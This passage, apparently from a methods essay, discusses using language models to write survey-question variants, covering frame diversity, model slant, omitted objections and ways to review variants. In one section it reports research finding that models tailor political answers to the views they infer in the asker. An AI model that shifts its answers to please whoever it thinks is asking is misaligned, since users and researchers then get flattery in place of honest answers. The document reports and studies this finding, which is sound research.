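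The **paraphrase** moves "contested" to the front and replaces two verbs. "Offer" is perhaps slightly gentler than "give", but the choice, the conditions and the order of the options are the same.

The **polarity reversal** has to start from the yes/no form, because the original offers two options and has no "yes" to turn into a "no". The reversal uses almost the same words as the yes/no form in a different order, and a "yes" to it corresponds to a "no" to that form. A model might instead have written "Should AI assistants withhold their own view?", but "withhold" suggests secrecy and so adds a frame, as "forbid" may. Even with careful wording, people who want AI assistants to stay out of politics altogether could answer "no" to both the yes/no form and its reversal.

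Each reframing adds one sentence and leaves the original question unchanged, so any difference in the answers is easier to attribute to the added consideration. The mere presence of an extra sentence might also affect people's answers, so it helps to include a version with a bland opening, such as "Many people now use AI assistants."

- **User choice** could favour either option. It may make an assistant's view seem harmless, since people can go elsewhere, or remind them that they would rather make up their own minds. A model asked for this frame might easily write "Should people be able to choose whether AI assistants give their own view?" That introduces a third arrangement and so changes the question.
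- **Elections** probably makes people more cautious about an assistant that gives its view, because the sentence brings influence over votes to mind.
- **Candour** probably works the other way. If an assistant leans to one side anyway, it may seem better for it to be open about it.

These directions are guesses until people have answered the variants. They also depend as much on the sentence as on the topic. "Some voters find it hard to work out which party they agree with" is also about elections, but it might make an assistant's view more welcome. Organisers who want to know whether elections matter to people should write at least one sentence on each side and make sure that the added sentences are true.

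The **accidental change** looks like a helpful clarification, but it settles whether the user had asked for a view, which the original left open. Someone who dislikes unprompted political opinions but has no objection to requested ones could choose "Only set out the main positions" in the original and "Give their own view" here. A rise in support for "Give their own view" would then look like a wording effect, when people had answered a different question. Both automatic checks that Liu and colleagues used would probably let the change through, because the options still fit and almost all of the words are the same. People will only notice it if they compare the variant with the list of conditions, and independent reviewers can later catch what the organisers miss.

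A prompt for the reframings can combine the useful features of the published ones. This is an illustration:

> Here is a survey question with its answer options. Write one true sentence to go before the question. The sentence should bring to mind how AI assistants might affect elections. Do not change the question or the options. Do not add conditions to the choice or suggest a new option. If you cannot do this, reply "not applicable".

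### Why fifty variants can contain few frames

That prompt names the consideration. If a prompt doesn't, the model may write fifty reframings that all raise the same two or three considerations, and the organisers would overestimate how many framings a result had held across. Similarity is harmless in paraphrases, which are supposed to share a frame, but it defeats the purpose of reframing.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves. They sent each model 100 open-ended requests, for things such as a motto or a product description, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases,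 models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute what these figures mean. They found that answers to the same request tend to have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas. Pairs of such answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The lowest figures for pairs of different models are therefore about what one would expect from different ideas on the same topic. However, the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

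The finding also suggests that filtering by similarity score may be a poor way to separate paraphrases from reframings. A reframing that adds one sentence to an unchanged question would presumably score high. Liu and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their cut-off of 0.80 is not directly comparable.

Counting ideas shows how varied models' answers are more clearly than comparing embeddings does. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. In 80.5% of the metaphors, time was compared to a river. Time was one of the less varied of the 12 topics they tested. Averaged over all 12, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

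They summarise such results with the *effective number* of ideas, which organisers can also calculate for frames. If *p*ᵢ is the share of variants that use frame *i*, the effective number is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). It equals the number of frames when all are equally common, and falls as one comes to dominate. Suppose a model writes 50 reframings of the political-views question, of which 40 are about bias, five about elections, three about user choice and two about candour. The model used four frames, but the effective number is about 2.0. In the metaphor experiment, the average effective number across topics was 3.3.

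None of this research counted frames in survey questions, and a question about AI policy may suggest more or fewer considerations than a metaphor does. It is also unclear how much better people would do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with people's, using 23 models and 13 languages. In its plots for four of the languages, the models' answers form dense clusters, while people's answers to the same prompts are spread thinly over the same area. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the earlier study partly because such plots reduce embeddings to two dimensions and can lose most of the variation. Still, the clustering appeared across languages in general, so prompting in another language is unlikely to be an easy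 way to find new frames.

### Getting more frames out of a model

Asking for originality has a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with five other prompts. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of what most models would write and then do something else. The poet prompt raised the variety of the pooled answers from 44 to 120, on a measure of roughly how many directions the embeddings spread in. Under the strongest prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. That count is also less certain because the labelling model failed to classify up to 45% of the new answers, compared with 20% before.

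The poet prompt apparently changed the language more than the ideas. Organisers need nearly the opposite for survey questions, because they want variants that add ideas, and startling language would distract from those ideas.

Asking for a list may work better than repeating the same request. Although the prompt asked for one metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered several, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. Excluding them reduced the effective number of comparisons from 6.2 to 1.9. This was not an experiment on lists, and five of the 15 models wrote most of them, so those models may simply have been more varied. But lists could plausibly increase variety, because a model can give its most likely answer to each of 20 identical requests but needs other answers to fill a list of 20.

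Organisers can therefore ask the model for a list of considerations before asking for any wording, much as Hitzig and colleagues had a model list viewpoints before it wrote answers for CoVal. For the political-views question, the list might also include the power of the companies that build AI assistants, the risk of factual mistakes, and people's tendency to defer to a machine that sounds confident. The organisers can merge equivalent items and request a few sentences for each remaining item, on both sides where possible.

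A second model can extend the list, but models from different companies can produce similar answers, as the river metaphors from three companies' models show. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. It is better to add considerations from people, such as campaigners who disagree about the issue or members of the public who have answered the question in their own words.

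### Removing duplicates and choosing the final set

Identical sentences are easy to delete, and a similarity score can pick out near-copies. Both methods miss variants that raise the same consideration in very different words, so someone also has to label each variant by frame. A model can label them first, and a person can then check the labels.

The labels should guide the selection. Haller and colleagues sampled at random from their remaining paraphrases, which is reasonable when all the variants are meant to share a frame. With reframings, a random sample tends to keep the model's uneven mix of frames. In the example of 50 reframings, a random ten would include eight about bias on average and could easily miss candour. Taking two from each frame gives eight variants with an effective number of four.

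Organisers benefit from having at least two sentences for each frame and direction, because with only one they cannot separate the effect of the consideration from the effect of its wording. But the number of variants grows quickly when types are combined. Lim and colleagues started with 52 prompts, reversed each one, and had two models each write two paraphrases of every version, for a total of 520 prompts. For the political-views question, three considerations with a sentence on each side make six reframings. Adding the bland opening and the question with no opening makes eight, and two wordings of each make 16. A survey of 1,600 people would then have 100 people per wording, or fewer if it also included polarity reversals. Organisers will therefore usually have to discard most of what the model produces.

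Organisers who use a language model to write variants of a question should record how they produced and chose them. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) advises researchers who use language models to classify texts to document their prompts as carefully as they would a questionnaire, and the same advice applies here. A useful record would include the model's name and version, the prompts, the list of things that had to stay constant, and every variant with the reason for keeping or rejecting it. Otherwise, readers can see that ten wordings gave similar results, but they can't tell whether the organisers rejected other wordings that might have given different results.

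## How a model's writing habits slant the variants

Even a complete record of which variants the organisers kept and rejected covers only the wordings that the model proposed. If one model wrote them all, they all share its habits: the words it uses most, the considerations it tends to leave out, and the phrasing it treats as neutral. The variants can differ in length, grammar and topic and still be slanted the same way.

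Suppose organisers want opening sentences for the political-views question. A model might write these three (the examples are invented):

- AI assistants can help people understand several sides of an issue.
- Many people look for balanced information before they make up their minds.
- Developers are working on ways for AI assistants to treat political topics fairly.

These three frames cover different topics (learning, what people want, and technology), but they all treat even-handedness as the standard, so they probably all favour the answer "Only set out the main positions" over "Give their own view". None includes an opposing argument, for example that listing a fringe position beside a mainstream one can make the two look equally respectable. If about 65% of people chose "Only set out the main positions" after each sentence, the organisers might report that the result holds across frames.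 They would have shown this only for one model's wordings, and adding more wordings from that model would not fix the problem.

Model-written variants could also be too mild. People's answers would then differ less between variants than between wordings written by campaigners or newspapers, and the organisers would underestimate how much framing matters. This can happen even when the variants, taken together, favour neither side.

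Most of the evidence on these habits comes from other kinds of text: news summaries, comments on regulations, answers to questionnaires and paraphrases of persuasive writing. It suggests what to look for in a set of survey questions, but not how large the effect will be.

### Milder paraphrases

Language models tend to make a persuasive text less persuasive when they paraphrase it, even if nobody asked for that. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) reports this effect in five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers took 200 short texts from sources such as clickbait headlines, election debates and charity appeals, and asked each model only to paraphrase them. To score the results, they trained a separate model on human judgments of 2,697 pairs of texts. A score of 3 means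 that the original uses much more persuasive language than the paraphrase, and −3 means the reverse.

All five models had average scores above zero. Human raters also gave a batch of Llama 3's paraphrases an average of 1.13, where 1 is a marginal difference and 2 a moderate one. They rated style, and the study did not measure whether the originals would have changed more minds. The originals were already persuasive, so the language had more room to become milder than stronger.

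The habit of toning down language probably matters more for reframings than for ordinary survey questions, which have little to tone down. A campaigner might say, "Nobody elected these machines to lecture us about politics." A model might paraphrase this as "AI assistants are not elected, so some people question their role in political discussion." The paraphrase keeps the point but loses most of its force, so it would tell organisers little about whether a result would hold up in a real campaign.

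The mildness also depends on the instructions. When Pauli and colleagues told Llama 3 that it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its typical paraphrase was more persuasive than the original, although they still asked it only to paraphrase. They also gave it the role of a right-wing politician. The more extreme the politician, the more persuasive the paraphrases were, and only the centre-right version still toned the texts down on average. The role that organisers assign to the model can therefore change the tone of every variant.

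### News summaries and the political centre

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, looked for a similar effect in political news. They gave nine models 1,000 articles, divided evenly between those already labelled left, centre and right, and asked for summaries of about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). In one instruction they asked for a faithful summary, and in others for a left-wing, centrist or right-wing one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the leaning of each summary. Most of the summaries that missed their target were labelled centrist.

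The result for faithful summaries is weaker than it first appears, because much of the apparent drift could come from the judge's labelling errors. For the five commercial models, the summary's label matched the article's label in 41% to 44% of cases, when guessing would give about 33%. But models also label the original articles poorly. In a separate test on 12,000 articles, the best of the nine models matched the existing labels only 48% of the time, and the commercial models, including Gemini, chose "centre" too often.

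The summaries with a requested slant are better evidence, because they show that Gemini could recognise a strong slant. It labelled 95% of the left-wing summaries by xAI's Grok 4 as left-wing, and 83% of Grok's right-wing summaries as right-wing. The figures were 89% and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 12% and 7% for Qwen 3, a smaller open model.

This affects the advice to write a sentence on each side of every consideration. If a model follows the instruction more fully for one side, the organisers get one sentence with a clear slant and another whose slant readers can hardly identify. The organisers might then conclude that only one side's arguments move people. It is also possible that Gemini detects left-wing framing more easily, but either way, asking for both sides doesn't guarantee a matched pair.

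Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may push models towards the centre. They did not test this, and the large differences between models suggest that models need not end up there.

### Plain text can gain a slant

Models can make text more dramatic as well as blander. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from two summaries of the same BBC article. The human-written summary reported that certain meats "have been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa", while a system's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

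Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries from 27 systems. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame or using evaluative words. Three OpenAI models voted on each summary, and a human expert labelled 320 of them. Within that sample, the expert agreed that 77.8% of the summaries the models had labelled framed were framed, and also found framing in 16.3% of those the models had labelled unframed. The researchers used these two figures to correct the totals. If the models flagged 60 out of 100 summaries, the corrected estimate would be 0.60 × 77.8% + 0.40 × 16.3%, or about 53%.

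That is about the rate for human-written summaries of political news, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded it. The human rate for health and science was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. One weakness is that the correction assumes the same error rates for every system. If the voting models tend to mistake rich, fluent writing for framing, their results would overstate how often the larger models use framing. Many of the systems are also old, and those trained on BBC summaries framed less than their counterparts without that training.

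The same model can make some texts more neutral and others less so. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. With GPT-3.5, 13.1% of the interviews went from positive or negative to neutral, and 11.5% went the other way. For product reviews, more shifted to neutral (11.3%) than away from it (3.1%). Some of these changes are presumably labelling errors.

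These findings may be compatible if models pull text towards a house style, making heated writing calmer and flat writing slightly more vivid. This is conjecture, since the studies used different models and measures. The task probably matters too. A paraphrase can keep everything in the original, but a one-sentence summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to keep is a way of framing. Writing an opening sentence for a survey question is similar to summarising, because the model has to pick one consideration and one way of putting it.

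### Missing objections

A careful reader can spot loaded words but can easily overlook a missing consideration. Some of the best evidence on what models leave out comes from *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of the comments that people and organisations send to US agencies about proposed regulations. The researchers gave models the proposed rules from 558 proceedings, asked them to write comments, and compared the claims in those comments with the claims in the human ones.

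Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of human claims. The published breakdown for GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, shows how the arguments differed.

| Share of claims | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

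The task could explain part of the gap in opposition. Spangher and colleagues summarise it as "I am proposing this rule, how should it change?", which invites amendments more than rejection. The human figure also doesn't measure public opinion, because people who object to a rule have more reason to write in. But neither point easily explains why arguments from values and experience almost disappeared.

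Assigning the model a role did little to fill these gaps. About three-quarters of the claims by labour unions were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Asking models to write as a union changed the positions in their text, but the arguments were still mainly about procedure and cost. For the GPT models, agreement with what unions actually wrote changed by only a few points.

The finding is a warning for organisers who ask a model to list considerations before it writes variants. For the political-views question, the list might include accuracy, disclosure and user control, which all concern how assistants should discuss politics. It might well omit the objection that machines shouldn't tell people what to think, or the worry of someone whose father repeats whatever he hears from his phone. Both could influence answers, but even fifty variants built from the model's list wouldn't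 show the organisers that either was missing.

Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of proposed rules leads models to write like lawyers and officials, though they did not test this. If they are right, variants of a short question in everyday words would be less slanted than variants written with a draft policy in the prompt.

They also measured how often the models agreed with people who had addressed the same point. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions 48% of the time. GPT-5 agreed most with industry, at 68%, and least with unions, at 61%. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions fairly often, though less than the models did. GPT-5's gap is small, but any lean towards industry would matter in a consultation about regulating AI companies.

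### Political lean and the person asking

In a US survey, 10,007 respondents also judged whether models' writing leans left or right, making 180,126 judgments comparing answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. They saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. The study measured perceived slant, which matters for surveys because a respondent who finds a question slanted may distrust the whole exercise. But the respondents read answers, which leave more room for a political slant than a one-sentence question does.

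The survey also showed that models are poor at predicting whether people will find another model's answer biased. This is one more reason to be cautious about Kennedy and colleagues' results, which rely on a single model's labels.

A model's apparent politics can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put multiple-choice political questions to six models and collected 30,990 responses. Sometimes they added a short sentence in which the asker identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 questions that divided the parties most. For 30 questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

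| What the prompt revealed about the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) | Cases in which the model expected the asker to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction had eight times as large an effect as the progressive one on the study's measure of distance. Part of this difference arose because the models were already close to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions, so they had less room to move further left. The wording may also have contributed, since a model could have taken "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an invitation to answer like one.

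Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a prompt with no information about the asker is not neutral for the model. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. A request to reword a survey question looks much like the prompts they tested.

This complicates the idea that a model's bias simply replaces the designer's. An organisation that campaigns for AI safety might say so in its prompt and receive variants that suit its views, which would reintroduce the designer's bias. This is an inference, because the experiment tested answers to questionnaires rather than question variants. Pauli and colleagues showed that a role can also change a model's writing, but they gave the role of tabloid journalist to the model, not to the person asking.

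Training can make an initial lean stronger. Liu and colleagues used their paraphrases as training data to study what happens when the opinions in that data are uneven. They trained three small open models on answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions where the groups' majorities differed, they counted how often each model's answers matched each majority. A model had amplified the imbalance if, for example, 70% of its training answers came from Democrats but more than 70% of its matches were with the Democratic majority.

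All five training procedures tested did this on questions covered by the training data. The models' preferences also spread to other questions, though less strongly. When models reasoned before answering, their choices stayed close to the mix in the data.

A modest imbalance among the people who write or rate a chatbot's training examples could therefore become a larger one in the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested multiple-choice answers from models far smaller than those organisers are likely to use, so they did not show that the imbalance carries over into writing. It plausibly could, for instance by affecting which objections a model produces first.

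### Changing the model that rewrites

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about survey wording, and some of it is reassuring. The researchers collected 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 paraphrased each statement and also wrote a version reflecting the opposite political side. The researchers then gave every version to 11 models and scored the answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

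Since GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, they repeated the work with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the rewriter. They call the difference in results "negligible", and for most models it was small. The appendix gives figures for nine models:

- With paraphrases, seven of the nine scores moved by less than 0.08. The other two, both for Falcon models, moved by about 0.15.
- With political opposites, every score moved by less than 0.1.

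A shift of 0.15 is not trivial, because even the most slanted models were only about halfway to the left end of the scale. The figures lack margins of error, so chance may account for some of the movement. Overall, though, the choice of rewriter had little effect on this measure.

That could mean that neither rewriter added a political slant, or that both added much the same one. Suppose a perfectly neutral paraphrase would have given a model a score of −0.20. If neither rewriter had a slant, the score would be −0.20 with both. If each shifted it by −0.10, the score would be −0.30 with both. The difference between the rewriters would be zero in either case. Distinguishing these cases requires paraphrases from outside the pair, such as ones by people with different politics.

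Models from different companies may share a slant. They often give similar answers to open-ended requests, as the river metaphors showed. Liu and colleagues also found a way that preferences can pass between models. They had a model with a known political, educational or religious lean answer common-sense puzzles, exam questions and maths problems, then trained smaller models on its answers. The smaller models picked up the lean even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions, and two of the three came from different model families. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are related in this way, but it does show that different brand names are only weak evidence that two models' slants are independent.

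Another gap is that the scoring method can detect a rewriter that favours one side, but not one that makes every statement easier to accept. The score is half the difference between a model's net agreement with right-wing statements and its net agreement with left-wing ones. If a rewriter made every statement milder and so raised net agreement with both kinds by 0.10, the score would stay the same. Yet Pauli and colleagues' results give reason to expect this kind of general softening.

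One of the published examples shows a slant that averages could hide. The original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". GPT-4's opposite version begins "It is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament". GPT-4 strengthened "good" to "crucial" and added "democratic", "cohesively" and accountability to the people. Hardly anyone would object to such a leader, so agreeing with this version reveals less about a person's politics than disagreeing with the original would.

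GPT-4 had moved the statement to the other side of the political spectrum, as instructed. One of the researchers checked all 178 rewrites by hand and found only two failures, so this one evidently passed. Checking that the political side has changed does not show whether the new wording is equally forceful, so checks on model-written survey questions would also have to compare emphasis.

### The model as the new designer

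People do not necessarily write fairer questions. Faulborn and colleagues criticise the Political Compass Test, which people wrote, for loaded statements, such as one saying that people who could work but refuse to "should not expect society's support". GPT-3.5 agreed with that statement and with one from the World Values Survey saying that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The scoring put these answers on opposite political sides, although a person could consistently hold both views. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, about half of the human-written summaries of political news were framed rather than neutral.

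A single group of people can also be as narrow as a model. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of the claims by industry commenters were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of those by law firms were about legal questions. GPT-5 mini's 60% for procedure comes from a different classification, but suggests a similar concentration. If a law firm drafted survey variants alone, they might well be less varied than the model's.

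The human comments covered more ground because many different groups wrote them. Unions raised safety, law firms raised legal authority, and individuals raised the environment, health and fairness. Replacing one human designer with one model therefore swaps one set of blind spots for another, and may not reduce them. Someone still picks the model, writes the prompt and chooses the final set, but it is harder to find out why a consideration is missing. The organisers can ask a colleague, but a model's explanation may not match what produced its text. Törnberg and Schimmel make a similar point about models' reports of what the asker wants to hear.

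Consultations that use the same model to write their questions may also share its slant. Separate organisations with separate writers tend to have different slants, and readers can compare their results. The gap between YouGov's and Rethink Priorities' figures for an AI pause gave readers a reason to look at the wording. If both had asked the same model for a balanced question, they might have used nearly the same sentence and reported closer figures without measuring public opinion any more accurately.

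## Checking and correcting the variants before use

Slant is easier to remove from a set of variants before anyone has answered them. For each variant, organisers can check whether it poses the same choice as the original, whether it is a sound survey question, and whether it leans towards one answer. A variant can pass one check and fail another, as some invented versions of the question about a six-month AI pause show:

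- "Do you favour or oppose halting certain AI work for as long as the government decides?" is easy to read, but it describes a different policy.
- "Do you favour or oppose the cessation, for half a year, of the pursuit of certain forms of AI development?" poses the same choice in language that many people would have to read twice.
- "Do you favour or oppose a sensible six-month halt to certain AI work?" is clear, but "sensible" favours one answer.

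### Equal meaning or only the same choice

Paraphrases and reframings have to meet different standards.

| | Paraphrase | Reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, conditions and answer options | Same as the original | Same as the original |
| Emphasis | Same as the original | Different on purpose |
| Factual claims | None added | True and not one-sided |

Organisers use paraphrases to measure how much answers change when only the wording changes, so they must check that each paraphrase means the same as the original. Otherwise, people may answer two versions differently only because the versions describe different policies. A polarity reversal must match the original just as closely in everything except its direction.

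A reframing needs to keep the same choice and the same options, and to make no false or one-sided factual claim. It doesn't need to give every consideration equal emphasis, and organisers would learn little from one that did. The rule about claims takes some judgment, because the consideration a frame stresses may help one side. "Some researchers use AI to look for new medicines" is true, and people on both sides of the pause debate could accept it. "A pause would delay life-saving medicines" presents a disputed forecast as a fact. If support for a pause fell after people read that sentence, organisers couldn't tell whether they had given medicine more weight or had simply believed the forecast.

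One way to test for equal meaning is to show people both texts side by side. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) did this with ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, each with a one-line description. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words with milder ones and told it not to add or delete any facts. They asked 87 conservatives to compare each original with its rewrite. The average rating was 5.74 on a scale where 7 means identical meaning, but in 24% of the judgments the rater said a factual claim had changed.

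Some of those raters were right to object. In a headline about an executive order on civil rights law, the model replaced "attack" with "criticism", although an order does more than criticise. A high average score can hide a change like that, so organisers should read the objections as well as the scores. They can also ask reviewers to describe someone who would have a good reason to answer the two versions differently. If reviewers can do so, the variant is not a paraphrase. For example, one variant added "when a user asks for it" to the question about political views. Someone who dislikes unprompted opinions from an AI assistant but welcomes requested ones would answer the two versions differently.

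### Finding faults in the questions

Survey researchers use checklists to find badly written questions. One of the most widely used is the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99). It has 27 yes/no checks for problems such as vague terms, two questions in one, missing answer options and wording that implies a socially acceptable answer.

In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-4 and people apply the checklist. They used 118 draft questions that master's students had written and already appraised themselves. GPT-4 and an expert with more than 20 years of experience appraised the same questions.

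| | GPT-4 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults flagged per question | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Share of possible clarity faults flagged | 31% | 42% | 69% |
| Share of possible sensitivity faults flagged | 8% | 28% | 46% |
| Share of possible answer-option faults flagged | 7% | 16% | 37% |

The sensitivity faults matter most for value questions. They include social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. GPT-4 was much less likely than the expert to flag this risk. Few people want to say they oppose fairness or safety, so a variant that attaches either word to one option can raise support for it. Models often treat even-handedness as the standard, so a model reviewing its own variants could easily overlook this effect.

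A longer list of faults isn't necessarily a better one. Roberts and colleagues didn't test which faults affected respondents, and they don't treat the expert's list as the truth. Experts also disagree. Three of them appraised 30 of the questions and flagged averages of 7.3, 10.6 and 11.3 faults.

GPT-4 is also an old model. On the same 30 questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6.1 faults per question, versus 4.3 for GPT-4 and about 6.5 for two novices. It flagged 31% of the possible sensitivity faults, more than GPT-4 (10%) and the novices (26%) but less than the experts (39%). Newer models may therefore miss fewer social-desirability risks, though 30 questions is a small sample.

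The prompt affects how many faults a model reports. In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) gave two 2023 versions of ChatGPT 262 questions, most of them from established surveys, and asked for up to five features of each question that people might interpret differently. According to Roberts and colleagues, in about 15% of cases the models raised problems that a human expert had not, and in about 5% they missed problems that the expert had found. These models reported too many problems by the expert's standard, whereas GPT-4 with the QAS-99 reported too few. Asking for up to five features probably encourages a model to find five. GPT-4 was also 15 percentage points more likely than GPT-3.5 to mention leading or biased wording.

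Organisers can measure a model's reliability by testing it on questions with planted faults. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) describes such a test, which used 20 deliberately flawed questions and, for comparison, seven from the European Social Survey. The best combination of model and prompt found 75% of the planted faults and raised few false alarms. Structured prompts that worked well on openly available models did badly on the commercial model. The open models found more faults but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Checking a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars, so organisers could add a few loaded or double-barrelled variants to each batch and check whether the model flags them.

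A survey question can score well on quality and still be slanted. In *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, Fuchs, Haensch and Weber scored 612 model-written survey items with a tool that predicts how well a question measures its subject. The prompt affected quality more than the choice of model did, and prompts that told the model to reason step by step scored best. With those prompts, the model also added an introduction to about 90% of items, compared with 12% when the prompt gave no such guidance. An introduction can easily change how a question is framed, so the prompts that score best on quality may also produce the most accidental reframings.

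### Judging whether a wording leans

A reviewer might hope to pick out the neutral variants and discard the rest. Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, argues that no political question is neutral and that researchers can measure only how one wording leans relative to another. In his model, the average answer to wording *q* is

*ȳ*_q = *θ* + *β*_q + error,

where *θ* is people's average underlying opinion and *β*_q is the push that the wording gives. If 60% of people support a policy, the true figure might be 60% with no push or 50% with a push of ten points, and the survey result can't show which. In a split-ballot experiment, however, *θ* is the same for both groups apart from chance, so the difference between their averages estimates *β*₁ − *β*₂.

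Kaufman says the experiment can take several thousand respondents to tell as few as five questions apart, so organisers need a cheaper way to screen variants first. They could ask experts, but experts may be poor judges of lean.

Kaufman wrote 11 statements on gun control, medical marijuana and refugees, most of them with a short framing clause. He put them to 1,000 people, each of whom saw one random statement per topic. He also asked 12 political scientists and public opinion scholars to rank the statements on each topic from most liberal to most conservative. The experts' rankings barely correlated with one another. On average, they expected the appeal to avert a humanitarian crisis to be the most liberal of four statements on accepting refugees, and the appeal to cheaper labour to be the most conservative. But the humanitarian statement got the most conservative answers, and the labour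 statement got the most liberal ones. The ranks don't show how large these gaps were, but two separate groups of respondents produced the same order.

Organisers can also ask members of the public to compare a question before and after a revision. Adhikari, Cannanure and colleagues (2025) used language models to adapt an American survey on climate opinion for South Africa, then asked 116 South African participants for feedback on both versions. They viewed the adapted questions slightly more favourably than the originals. But people can prefer a question that still leans towards one answer, so organisers should ask about that separately.

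### Kaufman's automated score

Kaufman proposed an early alternative to human judgment that scores the partisan lean of a question's words using a method called Wordscores. It does not use a modern language model.

1. He collected more than eight million speeches, statements and press releases by members of the US Congress from 1994 to 2017.
2. He labelled each text with its author's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists derive from votes in Congress.
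3. He split the texts into single words and two-word phrases.
4. The method gave each term a score based on the positions of the members who used it. Terms that Democrats use more have negative scores, and terms that Republicans use more have positive ones.
5. For a survey question, the method averages the scores of its terms and rescales the result.

His example question, about a legal way for undocumented immigrants to become citizens, scores −0.214, or strongly liberal. "Undocumented" scores −0.21 and "immigrant" −0.12, while "become" scores +0.12 and "way" +0.10. "Become" and "way" presumably have no political meaning for respondents, yet together they offset the score for "undocumented". The 12 scores he lists for this question add up to almost exactly zero, so the result must come largely from how the method weights and rescales them.

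Kaufman tested the method in two ways. Given a year of text by a member of Congress, it identified the member's party 86% of the time, though this is a much easier task than scoring a single sentence. He also compared its ranking of the 11 statements with the order of people's answers and reported a correlation of 0.691, against −0.159 for the experts.

The ranks printed in the paper give weaker correlations, about 0.36 for the method and −0.28 for the experts. Most of the method's success comes from gun control, where both the method and the experts ranked all three statements correctly. On marijuana and refugees, the method's rank correlation with people's answers was only 0.2, close to what guessing would give. The method still did better than this panel of experts, but the experts did worse overall than guessing would on average.

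The score would be even less useful for questions about AI. Its vocabulary ends in 2017, and it measures lean from liberal to conservative, while a variant about AI might favour developers over their critics. Kaufman warns that words can change connotations quickly and that other kinds of lean may need other training labels. The method also largely ignores word order. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that "was received well" but included controversial claims. Reversing the two halves of the sentence changes how favourable it sounds but would hardly change the score. Kaufman recommends using the score as a filter before ordinary pretesting, and organisers who build a newer version could use it the same way.

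### Rewriting a slanted variant

When reviewers find a slant, organisers can ask a model to remove it. Feroz and Kunst tested this in two experiments. In the first, 176 Republicans read each of the ten MSNBC headlines in either its original form or the version with milder words. In the second, another 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats read either the originals or versions in which o3-mini had restructured whole sentences. For example, o3-mini changed the accusation that a policy was "a license to discriminate" to a statement that it was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

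The researchers also had o3-mini answer as simulated readers with the same characteristics as the real ones. The table compares the effects on conservatives. Perceived bias is rated from 0 to 6, and trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

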